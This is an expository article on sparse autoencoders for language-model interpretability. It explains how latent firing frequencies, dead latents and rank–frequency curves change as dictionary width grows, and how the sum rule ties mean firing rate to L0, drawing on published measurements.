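# How the firing frequencies of sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary width

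## Sparse autoencoders, firing frequency and dictionary width

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is active, or fires, on some pieces of text and is zero on the rest. How often a latent fires depends partly on the number of latents in the dictionary, which the person training the SAE chooses.

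### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time is the simplest approach, and it mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

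According to the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Using these almost perpendicular directions causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too.

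Rare features seldom interfere with each other. If two features each occur independently on one token in a thousand, they occur together on about one token in a million. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of rarity in a network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

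That result comes from toy networks. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons with mixed meanings do not prove superposition in a real model, because a model with perfectly perpendicular features would also have such neurons if those features did not line up with the neurons. Still, the hypothesis gives researchers a reason to look for rarely active directions that outnumber the layer's dimensions. Classical methods such as principal component analysis cannot return that many.

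### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Write $x$ for an activation vector and $N$ for the number of latents. The encoder computes the activation of latent $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With a negative bias, the latent stays silent unless $x$ matches $w_i$ well enough to overcome it. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from whatever fired:

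$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction belonging to latent $i$ and $c$ is a constant offset. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising the following loss, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction and the sparsity unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction at length one instead.

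This L1 penalty penalizes the total size of the activations, so it controls the number of active latents only indirectly, and it shrinks the remaining activations towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) instead uses TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents on each token, so the researcher sets the number directly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary from token to token. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

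None of these losses contains a target for how often a particular latent should fire, so researchers have to measure firing rates after training.

### Width, L0, firing rate and dead latents

The width of a dictionary, $N$, is its total number of latents, including any that never fire. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on their 512-neuron layer. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces a set of public SAEs, recommends a smaller width of 262,000 to most users.

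Shi and colleagues distinguish a sparse autoencoder's width, which the researcher sets, from the number of features in the model, which is unknown. For the same reason, many authors now write "latent" where earlier papers wrote "feature", a usage that Shi and colleagues take from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It takes evidence to establish whether a given latent corresponds to one of the model's features.

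L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In a TopK SAE it equals *k*. It was below 300 in the three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gemma Scope 2 recommends an L0 of 30 to 60. L0 can vary a lot between layers of the same model, even when the SAEs have the same width. The twelve SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* have about 25,000 latents each, and their L0 ranges from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth.

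The firing rate of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is not zero. Bricken and colleagues call it feature density, and others call it frequency or, confusingly, sparsity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak, and so do nearly all other papers.

A latent's firing rate can differ from the frequency of the concept it seems to stand for, even in a clean case. Bricken and colleagues closely examined one such case, a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Nearly all of the strong activations were on Arabic text, but only a quarter of the weakest were. The latent also did not fire on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired instead.

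A dead latent is one that did not fire in a stated test sample. The sample must be stated because its size varies widely. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues followed them. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses 100,000. During training, Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 100 million vectors. The largest of these samples is about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and a latent that fires rarely can appear dead in a small sample.

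The other latents are alive, and their number is the effective size of the dictionary. In the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The number depends on the underlying model as well as on width. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with dictionary size and sparsity held fixed, the share of dead latents ranges from under 5% to over 95% across models.

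### How to draw a firing-rate histogram

A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is nonzero as the model and the SAE process a sample of text. A histogram of these frequencies shows how many latents fall in each bin, with bins of equal width in the base-10 logarithm of the frequency.

Suppose the sample is 10 million tokens and one latent fires on 50 of them. Its rate is 0.000005, or one token in 200,000, and the base-10 logarithm of that rate is about −5.3. With bins half a unit wide, the latent adds one to the histogram bar between −5.5 and −5.0. The table lists it with four other invented latents.

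| Firings in 10 million tokens | Firing rate | log10 of the rate | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.04 | −1.40 | −1.5 to −1.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.0009 | −3.05 | −3.5 to −3.0 |
| 50 | 0.000005 | −5.30 | −5.5 to −5.0 |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | −7.00 | −7.0 to −6.5 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | none (dead) |

The histogram uses a logarithmic axis because firing rates vary so widely. Bricken and colleagues give 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 as typical for their latents, and on a linear axis from 0 to 1, all of these rates would fall in the first bar.

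Dead latents have a firing rate of zero, which has no logarithm. The GPT2-Small SAE write-up therefore adds a tiny constant to every rate before taking logs, which puts the dead latents in a spike at the far left, separate from the rest. It treats a rate above 1 in 100 as suspiciously dense, though a few such latents are harmless (one might mark tokens that begin with a space), and its guideline is for most of the histogram to lie between about −5 and −3. *Llama Scope*'s rules of thumb are about 10% of latents inactive and fewer than 2% firing on more than a tenth of all tokens. These are practical checks for bad training runs. No theory implies that a good dictionary must have this shape, and histograms from real dictionaries often have two humps.

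The plot is less reliable near its left edge. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the lowest nonzero rate that can be recorded is 1 in 10 million, so the histogram stops at −7 for any SAE. Rates near that edge are also noisy. If firings are independent, a count of 50 has a standard error of about 7, or 14%, which is only 0.06 on the log axis, but a latent that fired once could easily have a true rate several times higher or lower. Real firings come in bursts, because a document that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again, so the true error is larger. A comparison between two widths is safe only if both use the same sample, or at least samples of the same size.

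### The rank–frequency curve

A second kind of plot shows the same rates against rank, with both axes logarithmic. Rank 1 is the latent that fires most often. In the table above, rank 1 has a rate of 0.04, rank 2 has 0.0009, and so on down to rank 4. The dead latent is not on the curve because a logarithmic axis cannot show a rate of 0.

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains why ranking latents by firing rate adds no new data. The latent at rank *n* has exactly *n* latents, itself included, with a rate at least as high as its own, so the curve is a cumulative version of the histogram. Because it needs no bins, it keeps the individual rates that binning discards.

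A straight line on this plot means that the rate follows a power law. It is proportional to $r^{-a}$, where $r$ is the rank and $a$ is the steepness of the line. For example, word frequencies in English follow a power law with $a$ close to 1, so the word at rank 200 appears about half as often as the word at rank 100. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the firing rates of SAE latents also tend towards a power law, and conjectures that the cause may be similar.

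With $a = 1$, every tenfold drop in rate brings ten times as many latents per bin, so the histogram keeps rising to the left for as long as the law holds. If the histogram instead peaks and then falls, there are fewer rare latents than the law predicts, and the rank–frequency curve bends downwards at its right-hand end. The same shortage can look quite different in the two plots, a hazard that *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes for power laws in general. SAE curves seem to bend this way. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found a roughly straight middle and a sharp drop among the rarest latents, although with a test sample of 100,000 tokens, the rarest rates are each estimated from only a handful of firings.

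Newman also gives two reasons for caution when part of a log-log plot looks straight. First, fitting a line to a log-log histogram gives a biased estimate of the exponent. On a million random numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, this method gave 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Second, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude. The two distributions have very different tails, so a fit to the middle of the curve is poor evidence about the rarest latents.

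### What changes when the dictionary gets wider

The typical latent fires less often in a wider SAE than in a narrower one trained on the same activations. *Llama Scope* shows the whole histogram of firing frequencies shifting left as width grows with *k* fixed at 50. The low-frequency tail of the distribution among alive latents also gets longer. Each time Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for their one-layer model, they found more latents and also rarer ones. The share of dead latents grows too unless the training procedure counteracts it, and Gao and colleagues treat this as one of the main obstacles to building large SAEs.

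It is much less clear whether firing rates ever stop falling as dictionaries widen. If a model has a fixed number of features, a wide enough dictionary could give each one its own latent, and widening it further would not reveal rarer ones. But the rates could keep falling for as long as there is text to train on if concepts can be divided ever more finely. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer latents and took this as a sign that they had not yet found all of their model's features, even though their widest dictionary had 256 latents per neuron.

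## Why firing rates must fall when latents are added

Firing rates fall partly because of arithmetic. A TopK SAE with *k* = 32 activates 32 latents on every token, whether its dictionary holds sixteen thousand latents or a million. A larger dictionary spreads the same number of firings over more latents, so the average latent must fire less often. This doesn't determine which latents become rarer, because the average falls whether common latents lose most of their firings or keep nearly all of them.

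### Firing rates add up to L0

Imagine a grid with a row for each of $T$ tokens and a column for each of $N$ latents. Put a 1 wherever the latent fires on the token and a 0 everywhere else. Counting row by row, each token contributes the number of latents active on it, which averages L0, so the grid contains $T \times L_0$ ones. Counting column by column, latent $i$ contributes its firing rate $p_i$ times $T$. The two counts must agree, and dividing both by $T$ gives

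$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = L_0$$

The mean firing rate is therefore

$$\bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{N}$$

With L0 at 32, the mean firing rate is 0.195% at a width of 16,384, or one token in 512. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide, with 1,048,576 latents, divides the mean by 64. The average latent then fires on 0.0031% of tokens, or one in 32,768.

Dead latents add nothing to the sum, so leaving them out raises the mean to L0 divided by the number of alive latents. This mean falls more slowly than the mean over all latents if the share of dead latents grows with width. In the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead at 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, total width grew 32-fold but the number of alive latents grew only about 11-fold. L0 is known only to be below 300, so the mean rate among alive latents was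 below about 0.029% in the narrowest SAE and below about 0.0026% in the widest.

The derivation doesn't depend on language, the model or training, so the identity would also hold for an SAE trained on random noise or one with random weights. A falling mean is therefore not evidence about what the model represents. Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, list among their scaling laws that the percentage of nonzero latents falls in inverse proportion to the size of the autoencoder. That percentage is L0/*N*, so it must fall this way whenever L0 is constant. The only empirical part of the law is that L0 stayed roughly constant.

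The sum of the firing rates also limits how many common latents a dictionary can have. If L0 is 32, at most 320 latents can fire on at least 10% of tokens, and at most 3,200 can fire on at least 1%. These limits are the same at every width, so nearly all of the latents in a very wide dictionary have to be rare. The median rate also cannot exceed twice the mean, because if it did, the rates of the top half of the latents would add up to more than the whole sum. At this L0 and a width of 1,048,576, at least half of the latents fire on at most 0.0061% of tokens.

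### What the sum leaves open

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can have very different distributions of firing rates across their latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make this point about JumpReLU SAEs. The standard training penalty for these SAEs is proportional to L0, and hence to the mean firing rate, so at a given L0 it is the same whether all latents fire at similar rates or a few fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. They note that almost the same argument applies to TopK SAEs.

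They also deliberately changed the spread of firing rates in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, by adding a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. This largely eliminated the latents that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens and hardly changed the shape of the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse for a given L0.

A few latents that fire very often can pull the mean firing rate well above the median. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, reports that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a 131,000-wide dictionary fire on more than 10% of tokens. That is fewer than 80 latents, but 70 of them would supply at least 7 firings per token on average.

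An idealised calculation shows how far the mean and the median can separate as a dictionary grows. Suppose the rank–frequency curve is an exact power law, so that the latent at rank $r$ fires at the rate

$$p_r = C\,r^{-s}, \qquad C = \frac{k}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} r^{-s}}$$

The rates must add up to $k$, and this sum rule determines $C$. If L0 stays at $k$, $C$ changes with $N$ only through the sum in its denominator, and the way that sum grows with $N$ changes at $s = 1$.

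**If *s* is below 1**, the denominator is approximately $N^{1-s}/(1-s)$, which grows without limit. This gives

$$p_r \approx k\,(1-s)\,N^{-(1-s)}\,r^{-s}$$

The rate at every rank, including those of the most common latents, falls by the same factor. Setting $r = N/2$ gives the median, and dividing it by the mean, $k/N$, gives a ratio of $(1-s)\,2^s$. This ratio is constant, so the median falls as fast as the mean.

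**If *s* equals 1**, the denominator grows like $\ln N$, so common latents still lose firings, but very slowly. The median/mean ratio is about $2/\ln N$.

**If *s* is above 1**, the denominator approaches a finite limit, and so does $C$. Common latents keep their rates no matter how many rarer ones are added. The median/mean ratio falls towards zero in proportion to $N^{-(s-1)}$.

With $k = 32$ and $s$ at 1 or above, the formula gives the first few ranks rates of more than 100%, so the table below caps these at 100% and rescales the others to keep the total at 32. (*SynthSAEBench* deals with a similar problem in its artificial data by scaling a power law to lie between a minimum and a maximum firing probability.) In every row, the mean rate is 0.195% at the smaller width and 0.0031% at the larger one.

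| Exponent *s* | Rate at rank 100, *N* = 16,384 | Rate at rank 100, *N* = 1,048,576 | Median/mean, *N* = 16,384 | Median/mean, *N* = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26% | 0.16% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3.43% | 2.32% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 3.66% | 3.58% | 0.025 | 0.003 |

The latent at rank 100 loses seven eighths of its firings at an exponent of 0.5 and almost none at 1.5. At 1.5, the median latent in the wider dictionary fires about once in 11 million tokens. Many such latents would appear dead in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a median over only the alive latents would be higher than the one in the table.

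Real curves are not pure power laws, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions. It is also unclear which row is closest to reality, because measured exponents lie on both sides of 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) report 0.57 and 0.74 for two Gemma Scope SAEs in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, while Peter and Søgaard report 1.00 to 1.20 for their own SAEs.

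### Dividing existing latents or appending rarer ones

The exponents on either side of 1 correspond to two ways of using new latents. One is to divide up the tokens that existing latents fire on. Suppose every latent in a dictionary splits into two, each firing on half of the old latent's tokens. The width doubles, every firing rate halves, and the sum of the rates stays the same. On the log-scale histogram, the whole distribution moves left by 0.3 (log₁₀ 2) and keeps its shape.

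This kind of division reproduces the power law with an exponent below 1. Two latents, at ranks $2r-1$ and $2r$, replace the latent at rank $r$, and each fires half as often as it did. On a power-law curve, this multiplies $C$ by $2^{-(1-s)}$, the same factor that the formula gives when $N$ doubles.

Alternatively, a wider dictionary could keep the old latents as they are and append new ones that fire on things rarer than anything it covered before. The histogram would then grow at its left-hand end and change little elsewhere. With L0 fixed, the old latents' total firings must still fall by as many as the new latents add, but this drop is very small if the new latents are rare enough. At an exponent of 1.5, the latents beyond rank 16,384 in the million-wide dictionary account for only 0.5 of the 32 firings on an average token. They account for 9.6 at an exponent of 1 and 28 at an exponent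 of 0.5, and drops that large are hard to describe as appending.

Division and appending are both plausible uses of extra width. Michaud and colleagues saw division when they trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. The more latents an SAE had, the shorter the arc on which each one fired. Their model of how an SAE allocates its latents predicts appending when every feature is simply present or absent, with each new latent going to the next most common feature. A real dictionary could easily do some of each, and cases of division are usually called feature splitting.

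The mean firing rate is L0/*N* whether the wider dictionary appends new latents or divides existing ones, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two. A better test is to match the latents that fire often in the narrow dictionary with their counterparts in the wide one and measure both on the same tokens. Appending is more likely if the rates stay the same, and division is more likely if they fall in proportion to width.

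*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) matches latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which equals 1 when two directions coincide. The paper uses a threshold of 0.7 for its SAEs on GPT-2 Small. If an old latent has several counterparts that divide its tokens without overlap, their firing rates should add up to its rate.

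Comparing the two rank–frequency curves at a fixed rank, as in the table, takes less work because it doesn't require matching latents. But it is a weaker test, since different latents may be at rank 100 in the two dictionaries. If the five most common latents each split in two, the curve at rank 100 would shift by only about five places, so the split would be hard to detect there.

### Why L0 has to match

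The mean rate depends on L0 as well as on width, so a change in L0 can look like an effect of width. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and a blue square activates only one. If all nine combinations are equally common, the mean rate falls from one third to one ninth. The extra width explains a factor of 1.5 in that threefold drop, and the fall in L0 from 2 to 1 explains the remaining factor of 2.

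TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid most of this problem because they fix L0. In JumpReLU SAEs and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, L0 depends on how training responds to the sparsity coefficient, and that response need not be smooth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that, on artificial data, a wide range of coefficients gave nearly the same L0.

Using the same coefficient at every width doesn't keep L0 constant either. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. L0 rose from 35.2 at a width of 768 to 43.8 at 6,144, then varied between 42.4 and 43.9 up to a width of 98,304. Overall, width grew 128-fold but the mean firing rate fell only 103-fold.

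The 25% rise in L0 is small next to the 128-fold change in width, but it matters a great deal for the test on common latents. A latent that kept its firing rate in the widest of these SAEs might have fired less often if L0 had been held constant. This is most likely to mislead between neighbouring widths, where the expected effects are smallest. L0 rose by 12% from 768 to 1,536 latents, for example.

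Under a fixed penalty, whether L0 rises or falls also depends on what the new latents do. Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE raised L0, while replacing groups of old latents with their finer-grained counterparts lowered it on average. Comparing firing rates without accounting for L0 therefore mixes up the change in rates with the change in L0 that partly causes it.

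Even the same L1 coefficient may penalize activations differently at two dictionary widths. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, the training code originally divided the L1 term by the dictionary size, so doubling the width halved the penalty on each activation. This division alone caused diagonal patterns in the plots, which disappeared once the researchers removed it.

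L0 also affects the number of alive latents. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) counted latents as dead if they didn't fire for five batches in a row. Among its TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, 81% of latents were dead at an L0 of 10 and 43% at an L0 of 32. At equal width, the number of alive latents therefore triples, from 19% of the dictionary to 57%. This is nearly as large as the increase in L0, so the mean rate among alive latents rises by only about 7%.

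Sometimes L0 changes by design. Peter and Søgaard compared TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents and set *k* to 64, 128 and 256, which keeps *k*/*N* constant and the mean firing rate at 0.39%. This suits their question of how well a dictionary works after pruning, but it cannot show the mean falling with width, and any difference in the slopes of their curves could be due to either *k* or *N*.

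In the scaling law that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) sets out, extra width reduces reconstruction error faster when more latents are active. If L0 drifts as the dictionary widens, the error reduction from the additional latents therefore changes too.

When a penalty sets L0 only indirectly, one can adjust its coefficient during training until L0 reaches a target, as *SynthSAEBench* does. One can also train several SAEs at each width and compare those with matching L0 values.

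The choice of shared L0 still matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in which two of five features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but in one with an L0 of 1.8, four latents had mixed in part of a correlated feature. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, they put the best L0 at around 200, far above the 32 in the examples here. Two dictionaries matched at 32 could both contain many mixed latents, perhaps to different degrees. Repeating the comparison at several values of L0 is safer, because it shows whether common latents keep their firing rates at each.

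## Frequency distributions measured at different widths

The sum rule determines the mean firing rate at any width, but the shape of the distribution around that mean has to be measured. Researchers have published a few such measurements, mostly as plots without numbers. The plots consistently show that most latents fire less often in a wider dictionary, but they show much less clearly whether the distribution also changes shape.

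### Histograms from narrow and wide dictionaries

Three papers compare whole histograms at different widths. Two use the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The third uses the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model.

| Source | Model and layer | SAE type | Widths | L0 | Text sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, neuron activations | ReLU with L1 penalty | 512 to 131,072 | Varies (same L1 coefficient) | Tokens from the training set |
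| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23 | TopK | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | 100,000 tokens for counting inactive latents |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream at layer 20 | JumpReLU | 16,384 to 524,288 | About 50 | About 20 million tokens |

Bricken and colleagues cover the largest range of widths, a factor of 256. They trained each dictionary on about 8 billion activation vectors and grouped the histograms by L1 coefficient, so width is the main difference within a group. They judged each histogram by the number of latents recovered and the firing rate of the rarest one. As width increased, the number rose and the rate fell, which they took as a sign that the model had features left to find.

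The rarer latents are weak evidence for that conclusion. At a constant L0, the sum rule alone lowers the mean rate as width grows, and the rarest member of a large group tends to be more extreme than the rarest member of a small one. If firing rates followed the same log-normal distribution at every width, with a standard deviation of half a unit on the log₁₀ axis, the rarest of 131,072 latents would typically fire about a fifth as often as the rarest of 512. Some very rare latents may also represent nothing, since Bricken and colleagues suspect that one cluster of them is an artefact of training.

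The growing number of latents is better evidence. If the model had only a few thousand features and each took up one latent, most of the latents in the widest dictionary should have been dead. But the number could also grow because new latents divide up old ones, in which case it would be weak evidence of how many features the model has.

The amount of training data also limits how far the rare tail can extend. Bricken and colleagues expected rare features to be harder to find because the training set contains fewer examples of them. A feature that occurs on one token in 10 million appears only about 800 times in 8 billion activation vectors. All the dictionaries had the same amount of data, so the wide ones had no more examples of rare features than the narrow ones.

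The cleanest comparison comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who trained SAEs at six widths, each double the last, with the same sparsity coefficient. At an L0 of about 50, the mean firing frequency fell from 0.31% in the narrowest SAE to 0.0095% in the widest, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The peak of the histogram and most of its mass also moved towards lower frequencies, but a cluster of latents with very high frequencies remained.

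*Llama Scope* compares only two widths, but does so at three layers. It describes the shift to the left as expected, since *k* is 50 at both widths. The mean does have to fall fourfold, from 0.15% to 0.038%, or 0.6 on the log axis. The histogram would move left by 0.6 and keep its shape if every latent's rate fell by the same factor, but it would stretch if rare latents became rarer by a larger factor than common ones did. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the shift in the median with the shift in the mean, and neither *Llama Scope* nor Lieberum and colleagues report medians. The Gemma Scope SAEs are public, though, so anyone with the computing power could compute the medians for all six widths.

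### Whether firing rates spread out as they fall

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) give numbers for several widths in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, but their SAEs reconstruct text embeddings instead of activations on individual tokens. Each embedding is a single vector that represents the whole abstract of a research paper, so a latent's firing rate is the fraction of abstracts on which it is active.

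OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model embedded 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. TopK SAEs were trained on each set of embeddings separately, with four values of *k* and five widths. The table gives the mean of the log firing rates in each SAE.

| Abstracts | *k* | *N* = 3,072 | *N* = 4,608 | *N* = 6,144 | *N* = 9,216 | *N* = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
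| Machine learning | 16 | −2.73 | −3.02 | −3.23 | −3.48 | −3.64 |
| Machine learning | 32 | −2.30 | −2.52 | −2.67 | −2.90 | −3.06 |
| Machine learning | 64 | −1.89 | −2.06 | −2.19 | −2.35 | −2.48 |
| Machine learning | 128 | −1.53 | −1.69 | −1.81 | −1.97 | −2.09 |
| Astrophysics | 16 | −2.72 | −4.80 | −3.20 | −3.42 | −6.27 |
| Astrophysics | 32 | −2.34 | −3.61 | −2.78 | −3.02 | −4.95 |
| Astrophysics | 64 | −1.95 | −2.78 | −2.28 | −2.47 | −3.48 |
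| Astrophysics | 128 | −1.89 | −2.14 | −2.25 | −2.54 | −2.70 |

The logarithms must be to base 10, because if they were natural logarithms, the rates would be too high to satisfy the sum rule. Averaging them gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which depends much less on a few very frequent latents than the ordinary mean does. Both means would fall by the same factor if every rate did, so if the geometric mean falls faster, the rates have spread out.

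In the machine-learning rows, width quadruples from left to right, so the arithmetic mean of the firing frequencies falls fourfold. The geometric mean falls 8.2-fold at a *k* of 16, 5.7-fold at 32, 4.0-fold at 64 and 3.6-fold at 128. The distribution therefore spreads out as it shifts toward lower frequencies when *k* is 16 or 32, keeps the same spread at 64, and narrows slightly at 128. At a *k* of 16, a typical latent fires on about 280 of the 153,000 abstracts in the narrowest SAE and about 35 in the widest.

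The astrophysics rows are less reliable. For *k* of 16, 32 and 64, the values at widths of 4,608 and 12,288 are far below their neighbours. One of them, an average log rate of −6.27, conflicts with O'Neill and colleagues' report that no latents were dead at the end of training. A latent that fires on just one of 272,000 abstracts has a log rate of −5.43, so the average can be lower than that only if some latents never fired. The calculation may have included dead latents and given them a tiny nonzero rate to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

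Comparing only the widths of 3,072 and 9,216 avoids the suspicious columns. The ordinary mean falls threefold over this range.

| *k* | Fall in geometric mean, machine learning | Fall in geometric mean, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 32 | 4.0-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 64 | 2.9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 128 | 2.7-fold | 4.4-fold |

In both sets of abstracts, the rates spread out at a *k* of 16 or 32, and their spread changes little at 64. The two sets differ at 128. A few dead latents could explain this, but so could a real difference between the two subjects.

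SAEs trained on tokens may behave differently. These dictionaries are only two to eight times as wide as the 1,536-dimensional embeddings, and the training sets are small. Training made about 50 passes over the astrophysics abstracts and about 90 over the machine-learning abstracts. Still, the results suggest that the effect of width on the shape of the distribution depends on *k*, so a comparison at a single L0 might not generalise to others.

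In the same paper's histogram of three SAEs, the largest SAE has the highest typical firing rate, but this isn't evidence that rates rise with width, because that SAE's *k* is also larger relative to its width. Across the three SAEs, width goes from 3,072 to 6,144 to 9,216 and *k* goes from 16 to 32 to 64, so the mean rate is 0.52% in the two smaller SAEs and 0.69% in the largest.

Medians would be easier to interpret than averages of logarithms, but none of these papers gives one for each width. Olmo and colleagues report medians for different types of SAE, but not for different widths. On GPT-2 Small with an L0 of 32, the median firing rate was 0.43% for a TopK SAE, 0.24% for a variant that also uses gradients to choose which latents fire, and 1.10% for an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. The type of SAE can change the median more than fourfold at the same L0, so a study of width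 should use one type throughout.

A median is also hard to interpret without knowing which latents it covers. If the TopK SAE has 15,360 latents, as in the paper's other fixed-width comparisons, its mean firing rate over the whole dictionary is 0.21%. The median over the whole dictionary can be at most twice that, so the 0.43% figure must exclude at least some dead latents. If the share of dead latents grows with width, a median over alive latents will fall more slowly than one over the whole dictionary.

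### Slopes of the rank–frequency curve

The slope of the rank–frequency curve also describes how unevenly latents fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −0.74 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. Over this range, the firing rate falls about 30-fold in the narrower SAE and 14-fold in the wider one.

These numbers come from only two dictionaries, which are too few to establish that firing rates become more even as dictionaries widen. The paper does not specify the layer, L0 or text sample for either SAE, so width may not be the only difference between them. Even if it is, one pair is not enough to distinguish the effect of width from ordinary variation between training runs.

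The range of ranks is also a problem. Rank 10,000 is 61% of the way down the list in a dictionary of 16,384 latents but only 31% of the way down in one of 32,768. The measurement on the narrower dictionary therefore gets closer to the downward bend at the right-hand end of the curve, which alone could make the measured slope steeper.

For example, suppose every latent in the narrower dictionary split into two that each fired half as often. The slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 in the wider dictionary would then equal the slope between ranks 50 and 5,000 in the narrower one. On a curve that gets steeper towards the right, the slope is gentler over that earlier range, so the measured slope would flatten even though the firing rates were as uneven as before.

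Measuring the slope over the same fraction of each dictionary, such as from the top 1% to the top 50%, would avoid this problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of six widths on one layer, so researchers could compare six slopes instead of two. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the slope varies at a single width. Without that check, the difference between −0.74 and −0.57 is also a poor basis for theories of how SAEs allocate their latents.

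### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

The cluster of very frequent latents in Gemma Scope seems to be an exception to the general fall in firing rates. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) study such latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

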